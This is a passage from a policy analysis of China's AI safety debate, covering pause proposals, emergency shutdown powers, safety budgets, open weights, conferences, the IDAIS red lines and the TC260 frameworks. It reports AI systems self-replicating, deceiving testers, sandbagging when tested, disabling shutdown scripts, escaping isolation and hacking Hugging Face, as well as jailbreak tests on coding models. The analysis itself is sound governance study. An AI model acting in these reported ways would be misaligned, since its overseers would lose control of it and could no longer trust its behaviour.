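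The metaphor suits misuse better than loss of control. If criminals use AI to find flaws in software, defenders can use AI to find and repair them first. But it is unclear how anyone would build a shield against the self-redesigning system in the 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote, or know whether the shield was strong enough.

### Arguments against a pause

Zeng's research centre surveyed 566 people online about the letter within a week and published the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). Roughly a third supported a pause, a third opposed it, and a third did not believe it would be effective. Opposition was strongest among people who worked on large models, at 46%. The sample is not representative, and Zeng had signed the letter, but the level of support is close to what Corvino and Li found among students a year later.

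Sceptics of a pause gave conflicting reasons. Some thought large models were too useful to stop. Others thought the models were too overrated to fear, and a few of this group did not want the state to favour large models with investment. A third group considered a real halt impossible and the letter "just a show". Still, 83% of those who opposed a pause supported a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

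Zeng accepted part of the criticism. He told Shen in May 2023 that six months was only a suggestion and would be too short to understand and prevent the risks, but much better than making no preparations. He was worried that companies were using the models of the time too early and too aggressively. His case did not rely on machines being about to outwit people, and he described those models as information-processing tools that only seemed intelligent.

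Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, was more optimistic. In the same newspaper he described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time they can, it is too late or too expensive to act. He argued that people have repeatedly escaped this dilemma by adjusting the rules as they learned. Manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and were still adding safety features such as airbags more than a century after the car's invention. He wanted strict limits on generative AI in high-risk fields and little more than labelling in ordinary office work and entertainment.

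The example of cars supports Liang only in part. Engineers could learn from crashes because each one harmed only a few people and left everyone else free to improve the design. If Yao and Zeng are right about superintelligence, the first serious failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Cars also had brakes before they were sold in large numbers, and supporters of a pause want the same order for AI. Liang conceded that generative AI was developing unusually fast, which weakens his argument because it depends on having time to adjust.

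Zeng was still arguing for caution in February 2026. He told a *People's Daily* commentator that it was better to "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety, and that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. The interview, which China Daily published in English, covers the superintelligence statement but not whether he signed it.

### A power to halt dangerous systems

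Chinese officials have found it easier to endorse an emergency stop than a general pause. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records, but he did not say who should press it.

In late 2025, the legal scholar Zhou Hui proposed that the State Council, China's cabinet, have the power to suspend high-risk AI temporarily. According to *AI Safety in China*, this power would act as a legal "safety valve". He cites leading AI scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. To prevent abuse of the power, he wants strict criteria for its use.

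Those criteria would be difficult to write. If the State Council had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it would probably act too late. If suspicion were enough, officials could shut down a company's project for reasons unrelated to safety. Using test results as an objective trigger could also fail. A rule based only on Fudan's first self-replication study would have halted models that posed little immediate danger, while a more capable model that recognised it was being tested could have passed.

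A national government also cannot stop a foreign laboratory. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an event run by China's internet regulator, proposed international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of models. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Some people inside American companies hold a similar position. After staff signed a letter in July 2026 about slowing AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of them did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

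Zhou's safety valve would be an addition to the comprehensive AI law that he and other scholars have been trying to design. His group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law led a separate draft, published in March 2024. Neither is an official bill. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists their main provisions:

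- licences for models with certain risky features;
- special oversight of general-purpose models above a certain size;
- a provision on aligning AGI with human values;
- a new government agency for AI;
- financial penalties for developers who break the rules;
- tax credits for safety research or equipment;
- exemptions from liability for open-source AI.

Officials can refuse a licence for a type of model they already know is dangerous, but they would need a safety valve, the power to suspend a system, for dangers they discover only after approval. A threshold based on size would miss some risks, such as the small model that copied itself in Fudan's second study.

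### How much to spend on safety

In October 2023, Yao and other scientists at the first IDAIS meeting asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion, according to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Before then, almost nobody in China had discussed a minimum for safety spending.

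Three prominent figures with business experience, Zhang Ya-Qin (a former president of Baidu), Lee Kai-Fu and Zhang Hongjiang, suggested lower figures of between 10% and 20%, though some of their proposals were for staff rather than money. Zhang Ya-Qin also helped to found the dialogues that produced the call for a third. He may have seen the larger figure as a goal for the world and the smaller one as something a company would accept.

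Zhang Hongjiang explained his reasoning at a public discussion in Beijing in March 2024, translated for ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). He said he had heard at a private meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. He asked whether 10% or 15% should therefore go to safety in AI, since AI might also cause human extinction. He gave no source for the 95%, and the comparison does not establish a particular figure for AI. Taken literally, it would justify far more than 10% or 15%.

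Whether a target measures staff or spending makes a large difference. A laboratory where a fifth of the researchers work on safety could meet Lee's target while giving them only a small part of its computing power. Because training and testing large models is expensive, those researchers might be unable to run the experiments they think most important. A spending target would include computing, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

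The definition of "safety" matters even more, because a company could meet a 10% quota without studying loss of control at all. By Ant Group's unverified figure, nearly 20% of its technical staff work on ethics, which would already put it near the top of the range. Concordia AI noted, as some supporting evidence, that Ant employees were the only lead authors of an international standard for testing the security of language models. Companies could also count work on the human feedback that makes chatbots polite, or on the filters that content rules require. Zhipu's published account of its safety work in 2024, for instance, was mostly about harmful, toxic or controversial content.

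Public figures for actual spending on safety are scarce. In the grants that Concordia AI listed in spring 2024, safety accounted for two of six research directions in the National Natural Science Foundation's 3 million yuan programme and one of 11 in its 20 million yuan programme. If every direction received an equal share, the two programmes together would have provided about 2.8 million yuan, or roughly $400,000, for safety. This figure leaves out companies, state laboratories and university salaries, so it is not an estimate of national spending. But these were among the few identifiable state grants, and they were far smaller than the cost of developing a frontier model.

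Few people in China argue openly against spending more on safety, but some show resistance by putting development first. In an essay for a magazine overseen by the internet regulator, the science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote that "development is the greatest security", though he also called for equal emphasis on development and governance. Huang has called for equal investment but doubts that it is achievable. The tax credits in the Academy of Social Sciences' draft law would pay companies to do safety work instead of setting a quota. They would also give companies a financial reason to label as much ordinary engineering as possible "safety", so the tax authorities would need a narrow definition.

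### The case for open weights

Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, thinks governments should encourage openness. At the March 2024 discussion, he said science advances well when basic research is open and companies compete over closed products. He accepted that extremists might misuse an open model, but thought anyone determined to do harm would find a way with a closed one too. He compared AI with biotechnology, which people can also misuse, and said the important task was to build a system that prevents and stops abuse.

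Zhang Hongjiang argued for open models on safety grounds, saying that outsiders can verify and review them more easily, whereas users of a closed model have to rely largely on what its developer tells them. He also thought that every model should pass a safety certification before release. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, was less idealistic. He thought the best company would never release its models, the second-best wouldn't either if it wanted to catch up, and the third and fourth might do so to gain an advantage.

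If Li is right, overtaking their American rivals could weaken Chinese companies' support for openness. They were still releasing very large open models in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the world's largest open-source model. Fortune (2026) reported that such models appealed to developing countries partly because they were often cheaper than American ones. A Fudan University report from July 2026 describes them as an international public good that lowers technical barriers for poorer countries.

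Independence from American companies has become a larger part of the argument since DeepSeek's rise. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan, wrote in March 2025 that DeepSeek's free, open models threatened America's technological monopoly and expected profits. Zhang, Lin and Han of Xinhua made a similar case after the Hugging Face break-in, because American models' safety filters had led the victim to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

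Although Xinhua overstated that model's role, the filters did obstruct a legitimate investigation. A hospital or power company could face the same problem during an attack if it depended on a foreign provider. But an open-weight model would also help an attacker in the same way it helped Hugging Face, because its developer cannot refuse a request made on somebody else's computer.

### The case for limits

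Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warns that models with their safeguards removed make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials, which increases the risk of terrorism. Her argument counters Xue's claim that determined people will always find a way. A skilled scientist might, but the concern is people who have the intention and lack the skill. Tsinghua AIR reported that the 2026 IDAIS meeting in London warned about AI-driven hacking by the same group.

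In November 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards.

These results show that the models' safeguards were weak, but not that openness was the cause, because CAICT did not report the same tests on closed models. A successful attack also requires more than working code. Openness does limit what a developer can do after a bad result. The owner of a closed model can add a filter the same day and suspend suspicious accounts, but anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it even after the developer publishes a safer version.

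The same problem limits other remedies. The State Council could use Zhou's safety valve to order a company to stop distributing an open-weight model, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, especially those abroad. Xue's system for stopping abuse would also be harder to run, because nobody monitors what users do with a model on their own machines. In biotechnology, governments can at least restrict who handles dangerous pathogens.

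The scholars' draft laws tend to favour open release. Zhang Linghan's draft would exempt some open-source models from many legal requirements, according to Bit Wise. An exemption makes sense for a university group that publishes a small model and earns nothing from it. It would be risky for a frontier model, because the developer would have fewer legal duties even though mistakes cannot be undone once the weights are public. A company might also release a model's weights partly to escape the rules for closed models.

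The exemption could be safer if lawmakers granted it only to models that had passed Zhang Hongjiang's certification. Users can remove a model's refusals, so besides checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, testers would need to retrain it to comply, as an attacker would, and then measure how much help it gives.

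## Journals, conferences and institutes

Where Chinese experts speak affects what they can say, who hears it and whether anyone who disagrees will reply. Huang Tiejun argued for stronger shields in an interview, Zhou Hui proposed a safety valve in an academic journal, and Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang praised open models on stage in Beijing.

### English for engineers, Chinese for everyone else

Chinese researchers publish most of their technical safety work in English, including the paper on FLAMES, which tests models in Chinese for Chinese values. They post their papers on arXiv, an American preprint website, and present them at international conferences. ArXiv's moderators screen papers but do not peer review them, so a team can release an alarming result quickly, as Fudan University's did with its self-replication study. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes two sets of test questions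 posted on arXiv. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Tianjin University's OpenEval checks whether models show signs of seeking power or cooperating with other AI systems.

Publishing in English also helps researchers' careers, because citations and prizes at international conferences are standard measures of success. Safety research was a riskier career choice. Fu Jie, the interpretability researcher, told Sixth Tone in early 2024 that people needed to know such work "won't hold their careers back". He was then a visiting scholar in Hong Kong, and by July 2025 he had a post at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

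Lawyers and social scientists write mainly for Chinese journals. These journals need a state licence and an official sponsor, usually a university, an academy or a party school, but they can still publish criticism. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou argues in his essay that existing AI rules are fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly enforced. He also wants a law that stops AI from improperly expanding the power of public bodies as well as private ones.

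The same issue of the newsletter covers Zhou's essay, Xiao Xi's article on biological terrorism and the English paper on PACEbench, Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test. The three would be more useful together, because Zhou needs strict criteria for suspending a dangerous system and PACEbench offers a way to measure one danger before a model's release. Xiao worries about models with their safeguards removed, and an engineer could test how much such a model would help an attacker. But according to the newsletter's summary, Zhou relies on famous scientists' warnings for his worst case, and the success rates in the PACEbench paper give a lawyer little help in drafting a rule.

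The split also misleads readers. Foreigners who read only the English papers will see a lot of measurement and little argument about what the state should do, while Chinese readers who rely on Chinese sources may get the opposite impression. CAICT, for instance, reported in November 2025 that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks while Chinese ones mostly check compliance with domestic laws and values. That description fits the tests companies must pass before launching a chatbot reasonably well, but it fits SALAD-Bench and OpenEval poorly.

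A few texts do not fit this division. Huang, Gao Wen and their colleagues published their 2021 paper, a technical argument, in a Chinese engineering journal. In May 2024 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined foreign scientists in the American journal *Science* to warn of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

### BAAI's June conference

BAAI runs a conference in Beijing every June and chooses the speakers. Most are scientists, and the discussion is more technical than at the government's events. The 2023 conference included its first full day on AGI safety and alignment, and BAAI held another safety forum in 2024. Foreign speakers at the two events included Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes.

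The 2024 conference also produced an early public sign that China might set up its own safety institute. Singer and colleagues report that when Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the subject during a panel, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. CnAISDA appeared eight months later.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is an unusual host for discussions of AI risk because it also builds large models. The United States has since put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. This may make American institutions more cautious about working with it.

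### The World Artificial Intelligence Conference

WAIC in Shanghai is much larger and more official. Central ministries and the city government back it, companies fill an exhibition hall, and more than 100 smaller forums take place around the main sessions. No official as senior as the premier attended in 2023, but Premier Li Qiang attended in 2024 and 2025, and Xi Jinping in 2026.

Speakers have given blunt warnings despite the official setting. In 2024 Yao told the conference that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zhou Bowen first presented his 45-degree law that year. Concordia AI held a forum where speakers including Gao Wen, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yoshua Bengio discussed the limits of existing safety methods.

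In July 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first time safety had been given a main session. Yao, Xue, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the speakers. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, said there that several institutions had established CnAISDA with the government's support, which no official had publicly confirmed before. In another main session, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. He had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety, and his warning drew the most attention from specialists.

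The plenary mainly produced a new version of the companies' December 2024 safety pledge, which five more companies joined, in addition to the original 17. Concordia AI compared the two texts. In the new one, the signatories promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which they did not define, and to take part in international dialogue. They also dropped the references to agents and to AI with a physical body, half a year before OpenClaw made agents a national concern. CAICT published 43 examples of how companies were keeping the pledge, but most were too general to show what any one company did.

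Attention grew in the headline sessions but not across the whole programme. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 in 2024.

Xi Jinping's keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026 was his first appearance in the event's nine-year history, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand were in the audience, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). He called for constant work to "forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati says she believes he had not publicly applied the phrase 失控 ("loss of control") to AI before. She doubts that the speech shows concern about misaligned goals, because Chinese leaders use "control" for several things, including political control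 and reliance on domestic technology.

Samm Sacks, another contributor to the collection, noticed that officials and academics on the main stage used careful language that companies could take as guidance, while the smaller forums discussed how to govern agents in more depth. Speakers at those forums asked whether an agent should have legal status and liability, and whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number from manufacture to disposal. Concordia AI's forum covered open weights and self-improving AI.

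*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes differing impressions from two observers from the Asia Society, an American organisation. Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and describes a safety community that has matured quickly. Alvin Graylin writes that China's leading developers treat safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. The accounts are compatible, since Triolo concentrated on institutes that study safety and Graylin talked to companies. A visitor who attended only the safety forums would get too favourable a picture of how the companies treat safety.

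### The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, organises the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. Despite the regulator's role, participants have been able to discuss loss of control over AI. Zhang Bo spoke about it there in 2022, and in November 2025 a committee of the conference published the proposal for emergency protocols that Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. They warned of dangers to "even human survival" and objected that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border testing of frontier models. They wanted the United Nations to coordinate shared tests, early warnings and joint limits on the use of AI in weapons-related fields.

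According to AI Safety in China, the official accounts of the 2025 opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not mention its safety at all. Experts could therefore publish a stark warning at the regulator's conference without any senior official having to agree with it. Much the same was true at WAIC until Xi's speech in 2026.

### University institutes and Zeng Yi's centres

Chinese universities give their scholars more freedom than a ministry would, but the universities are not independent of the state. Their presidents are generally party officials, and their research priorities follow national goals.

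Tsinghua University has the strongest group in policy. Xue Lan runs its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which holds an annual international forum. The institute's honorary chair is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who also leads Tsinghua CISS, and the two bodies share many staff. Yao heads Tsinghua's College of AI. Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance is more technical. Concordia AI counts the center and Yang Yaodong's alignment laboratory as one research group. A Peking University team also led a long paper on deception by AI systems, to which two people from Concordia AI contributed.

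Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded the Center for Long-term AI, and leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works for the city and appears to test Chinese models. His teams produced the 2021 survey on strong AI, the poll on the pause letter and the ForesightSafety tests, and he co-led the Wuzhen proposal. Readers could easily mistake these four projects, issued under different institutions' names, for independent signs of Chinese concern. The same mistake is possible with Xue and Fu, who are active at I-AIIG, around CnAISDA and in the international dialogues.

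### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a Chinese counterpart that could talk to them. In June 2024, the month of the BAAI panel, Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Several groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute. New bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that were billed as representing China. That September, in a slide shown at the United Nations, Zeng named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the rough equivalent of a safety institute.

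CnAISDA made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the event. In its founding document, CnAISDA calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. "Development" comes before "safety" in the association's Chinese name but after it in the English name. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect the different audiences.

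The members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID, another research body under the industry ministry. Unlike the others, CCID had done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

Analysts outside the government give two main reasons why China chose a network over a new agency. The government did not have to pick a winner among the rival groups, and it could decide later who should regulate frontier AI. Canada, France and India had also spread the job across existing organisations, so the design was respectable abroad. Triolo adds that China governs semiconductors and quantum technology through overlapping institutions too. The first reason has the best support, since there were rival groups, but the government has not published its own explanation.

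CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI already ran tests, so a central laboratory would have duplicated some of their work. Compulsory tests would also have placed new demands on developers while the government wanted AI to spread quickly through the economy.

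A year later Graylin and colleagues still saw no independent national evaluator. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory the most capable candidate, partly because it trains large models and so understands them. But training models also makes it a competitor of the companies it would evaluate, and he found little public evidence that it can demand access to their models before release. CnAISDA could at least publish its members' results side by side without a new laboratory or law.

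### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has run the meetings with a different partner in nearly every city. Participants talk in private for a few days, then sign a public statement in English and Chinese. The number of signatories with mainland Chinese affiliations rose from four at the first meeting to 13 in Beijing and 15 in Shanghai, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

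| Meeting | Main addition |
| --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | A call for coordinated research and governance, with a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, a framework for assuring governments that systems are safe, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence of deception in existing systems; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
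| London, April 2026 | Cooperation against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing statement has been the most influential. Its signatories include Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance. The wording below comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and a Silicon UK report.

| Red line | What the signatories want to rule out |
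| --- | --- |
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or build others at least as able, without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its power and influence unduly |
| Help with weapons | A system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to break the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
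| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |
| Deception | A system that can mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross another red line |

Most of these lines limit what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it, while the line on power seeking limits behaviour. A limit on ability is much stricter, and it has become awkward as models have improved. Fudan's systems had human approval to copy themselves but needed no assistance, so on a literal reading they crossed the first line within nine months. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents suggests that some models have also reached the line on cyberattacks, or come close to it. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" make it debatable whether the other lines have been crossed. Zhang Peng could say that Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model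 complies with the first line as long as people approve and assist each round of training, but it is unclear what "fully" would then mean.

The Beijing statement had already made developers responsible for showing that their systems would not cross the red lines. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out how governments might hold them to this. It called for developers to demonstrate compliance to their own country's authorities, and for incident reports, contingency plans and possibly making market access conditional on compliance. China would need an authority with the right to demand this evidence, which CnAISDA does not have. The idea of safety as a global public good had appeared two months earlier in a paper by several Chinese institutions, with Xue as lead drafter. He also signed the Venice statement, so the influence probably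 ran in both directions.

In the Shanghai statement of 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Pan Xudong, who led Fudan's self-replication studies, and Gao Qiqi, a Fudan professor of international relations, both signed it. IDAIS is one of the few places where engineers and social scientists sign the same text. The London meeting focused on misuse, though Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) also mentions the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

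People who sign the statements do not commit their employers. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed a statement in Shanghai, and four months later CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Zhu Songchun, Dong Ting, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who have all criticised some part of the case for alarm, are not on the guest lists of the first four meetings. The statements are good evidence that a group of senior Chinese scientists takes extreme risks seriously, but they do not show how many others agree.

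IDAIS is one of several channels. By May 2024, Concordia AI had counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, two of them mainly about frontier safety. A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 involved different people. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Pan alongside Xiao Yajun of Huawei. Four months later, Huawei's chairman argued that Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks.

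### Where opponents could argue

Fu Ying and Bengio disagree about open models. In a newspaper article on CnAISDA's launch in February 2025, she challenged his warning that releasing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but thought their transparency helps people find problems. Five months later, both signed the Shanghai statement, whose three recommendations do not settle the question.

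Closed meetings can be franker. At WAIC in 2025, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua centres and several foreign partners held a workshop on early warning and crises under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. The rule protects Chinese scholars who want to test unpopular ideas, but it also means that outsiders cannot see who persuaded whom or revisit the argument later.

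China lacks a public forum where opponents have to answer each other over time. The public discussion of open models in Beijing in March 2024 came fairly close, but it was a single event. Yao thinks that sufficiently intelligent language models will deceive people, while Zhu thinks language models are a dead end. It would be useful to know what result would make either of them reconsider. The Beijing red lines open with a comparison to the Cold War, a kind of comparison that Su and Jia consider a trap. A written exchange between the two of them and Xue could establish whether they disagree about the danger or only about the treaty.

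A journal could fill the gap at little expense by inviting a critic to reply to each major article and publishing both pieces in Chinese and English. Debate would be harder to arrange on subjects where the party has already taken a position. China Media Project argues that the party's goal of using AI to build national strength seriously constrains what scientists and companies can do. An editor could probably find two professors to debate whether language models can scheme, but would have much more trouble finding one willing to defend an American proposal for a slowdown after the foreign ministry had called it fearmongering.

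## How academic arguments reach policy, and what limits them

Chinese scholars rarely have to answer one another in public, but officials still draw on their work when writing rules. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI regulation, gives the fullest account of how this happens, tracing China's early AI rules back to the people who suggested their contents. Those rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and their main purpose is to control information. Since 2023, the idea that AI could escape human control has entered official guidance in a similar way, but it has not yet entered binding law.

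### Sheehan's policy funnel

Sheehan (2023) describes a four-layer "policy funnel" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. A change in the real world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a possible problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and the party's ideology determine whether it counts as a problem and which solutions are acceptable. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over what to do, in a layer Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of the suggestions into rules. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers, and most of the work on the early AI rules took place in the last two.

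The December 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms shows how academic arguments reach policy. The party had worried since 2017 that apps such as ByteDance's were choosing people's news for them. During policy discussions, academics and journalists documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the regulator added protections for them. Companies influence regulation in the same way. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfakes", and the term was used in the title of the 2022 rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, credits investigative journalism and "corporate thought leadership" with helping to shape the rules.

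The Cyberspace Administration drafted these regulations, often with help from scholars at think tanks under other ministries. It needed this help because its own officials seem to have had little technical knowledge. When they first met AI companies to discuss the companies' algorithms, company staff reportedly resorted to explaining them with metaphors.

Expert influence may sometimes loosen rules. The regulator's draft rules for chatbots, published in April 2023, required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated how to keep the content controls without badly damaging the industry, and the final version was much less restrictive. The debate is the most likely reason for the change, but Sheehan's paper does not establish this because it came out before the final version.

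Scholars who want to influence policy on frontier risk usually start with an article or a talk. An advisory post, like Xue Lan's at the State Council, gives more direct access. Party newspapers reach officials who don't read engineering journals, and standards committees let scientists help write official documents.

Lawyers can also draft a whole statute, but this has been the slowest route. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing an AI law. In early 2026 both main groups of scholars working on unofficial drafts gave more attention to extreme risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group wants developers to guard against catastrophes caused by technical loss of control or cascading failures. The group at China University of Political Science and Law wants emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable. In August,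 more than three years after the State Council's announcement, a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into legislation, The Straits Times reports.

### Loss of control in party newspapers and official frameworks

Official interest in controlling AI is older than the present debate and did not depend on the idea that AI could have goals of its own. In 2018, the year Gao Wen briefed Xi and other leaders on AI, Xi said China must ensure that the technology was safe, reliable and controllable. In 2021, an expert committee connected to the science ministry wrote that people should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it.

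When Gao called for safe and controllable AI in his newspaper articles of late 2023, he used terms that his readers in the party already knew. He added discussion of alignment and possible human extinction. The familiar terms probably made his warning easier to publish, because they made it look like an extension of existing policy.

Zhu Songchun raised frontier AI risk at the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory body, whose members can make proposals that the government is free to reject. His advice was mixed, because he had also urged China to pursue AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme.

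Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article on loss of control, in May 2024. It reached Chinese readers through a full translation by Tsinghua University. TC260 issued its first AI safety framework in September 2024.

| Text | What it contains on control | Evidence of academic influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
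| Gao Wen's articles, late 2023 | AGI could lead to human extinction | A scientist wrote them |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Inferred from similar ideas in scholars' work |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | This might follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Documented: universities and laboratories appear in the acknowledgements |
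| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI must always remain under human control | Inferred from shared terms |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself; some models have resisted shutdown | Documented in general terms: research institutes took part |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints | Unknown |

TC260 said only that it could not rule out the scenario in its 2024 framework, but AI Safety in China still described the framework's treatment of frontier risks as substantial. Self-copying and power seeking were both among the red lines that Xue, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun had signed in Beijing six months earlier. Self-awareness was not, but it resembles the "autonomous consciousness" in the 2021 paper by Huang, Gao and their colleagues. These similarities suggest that the drafters had read Chinese scientists'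 work, but they could also have found all these ideas in foreign books and papers.

The evidence is firmer for the second version. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the version's acknowledgements include leading research laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. This shows that academics took part, but not who wrote the passage on loss of control or whether anyone objected to it. As remedies, the drafters proposed that people keep the final say at critical stages of a system's operation and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

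Hong Yanqing of Beijing Institute of Technology wrote one of the expert explainers that accompanied the framework's release. He thought one of the framework's most important changes was to bring existential risks into policy. An explainer like his shows how a well-placed scholar reads a document, and officials may follow that reading when they apply it, but it doesn't show what persuaded the drafters.

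The wording changed most in the third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface says AI has already begun to show a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), and raises the question of whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to predict and control it. The list of models' inherent flaws, which includes made-up answers, now also includes behaviour such as deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A boxed note gives examples from what it calls industry reports, in which some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some did deliberately worse when they noticed a test, and others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely matches the Hugging Face incident.

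In two years, loss of control had gone from a distant scenario to something with recorded examples. The new passage does not mention consciousness, which removes one of the oldest confusions in the Chinese debate. Events and experiments probably did more to cause these changes than any scholar's argument, as Sheehan's model would predict. CAICT had cited some of the same evidence in January 2026 and may have brought it to the drafters' attention. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two bodies linked to internet regulation among the drafters but mentions research institutes and companies only as groups.

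### How Xi's words came back into the framework

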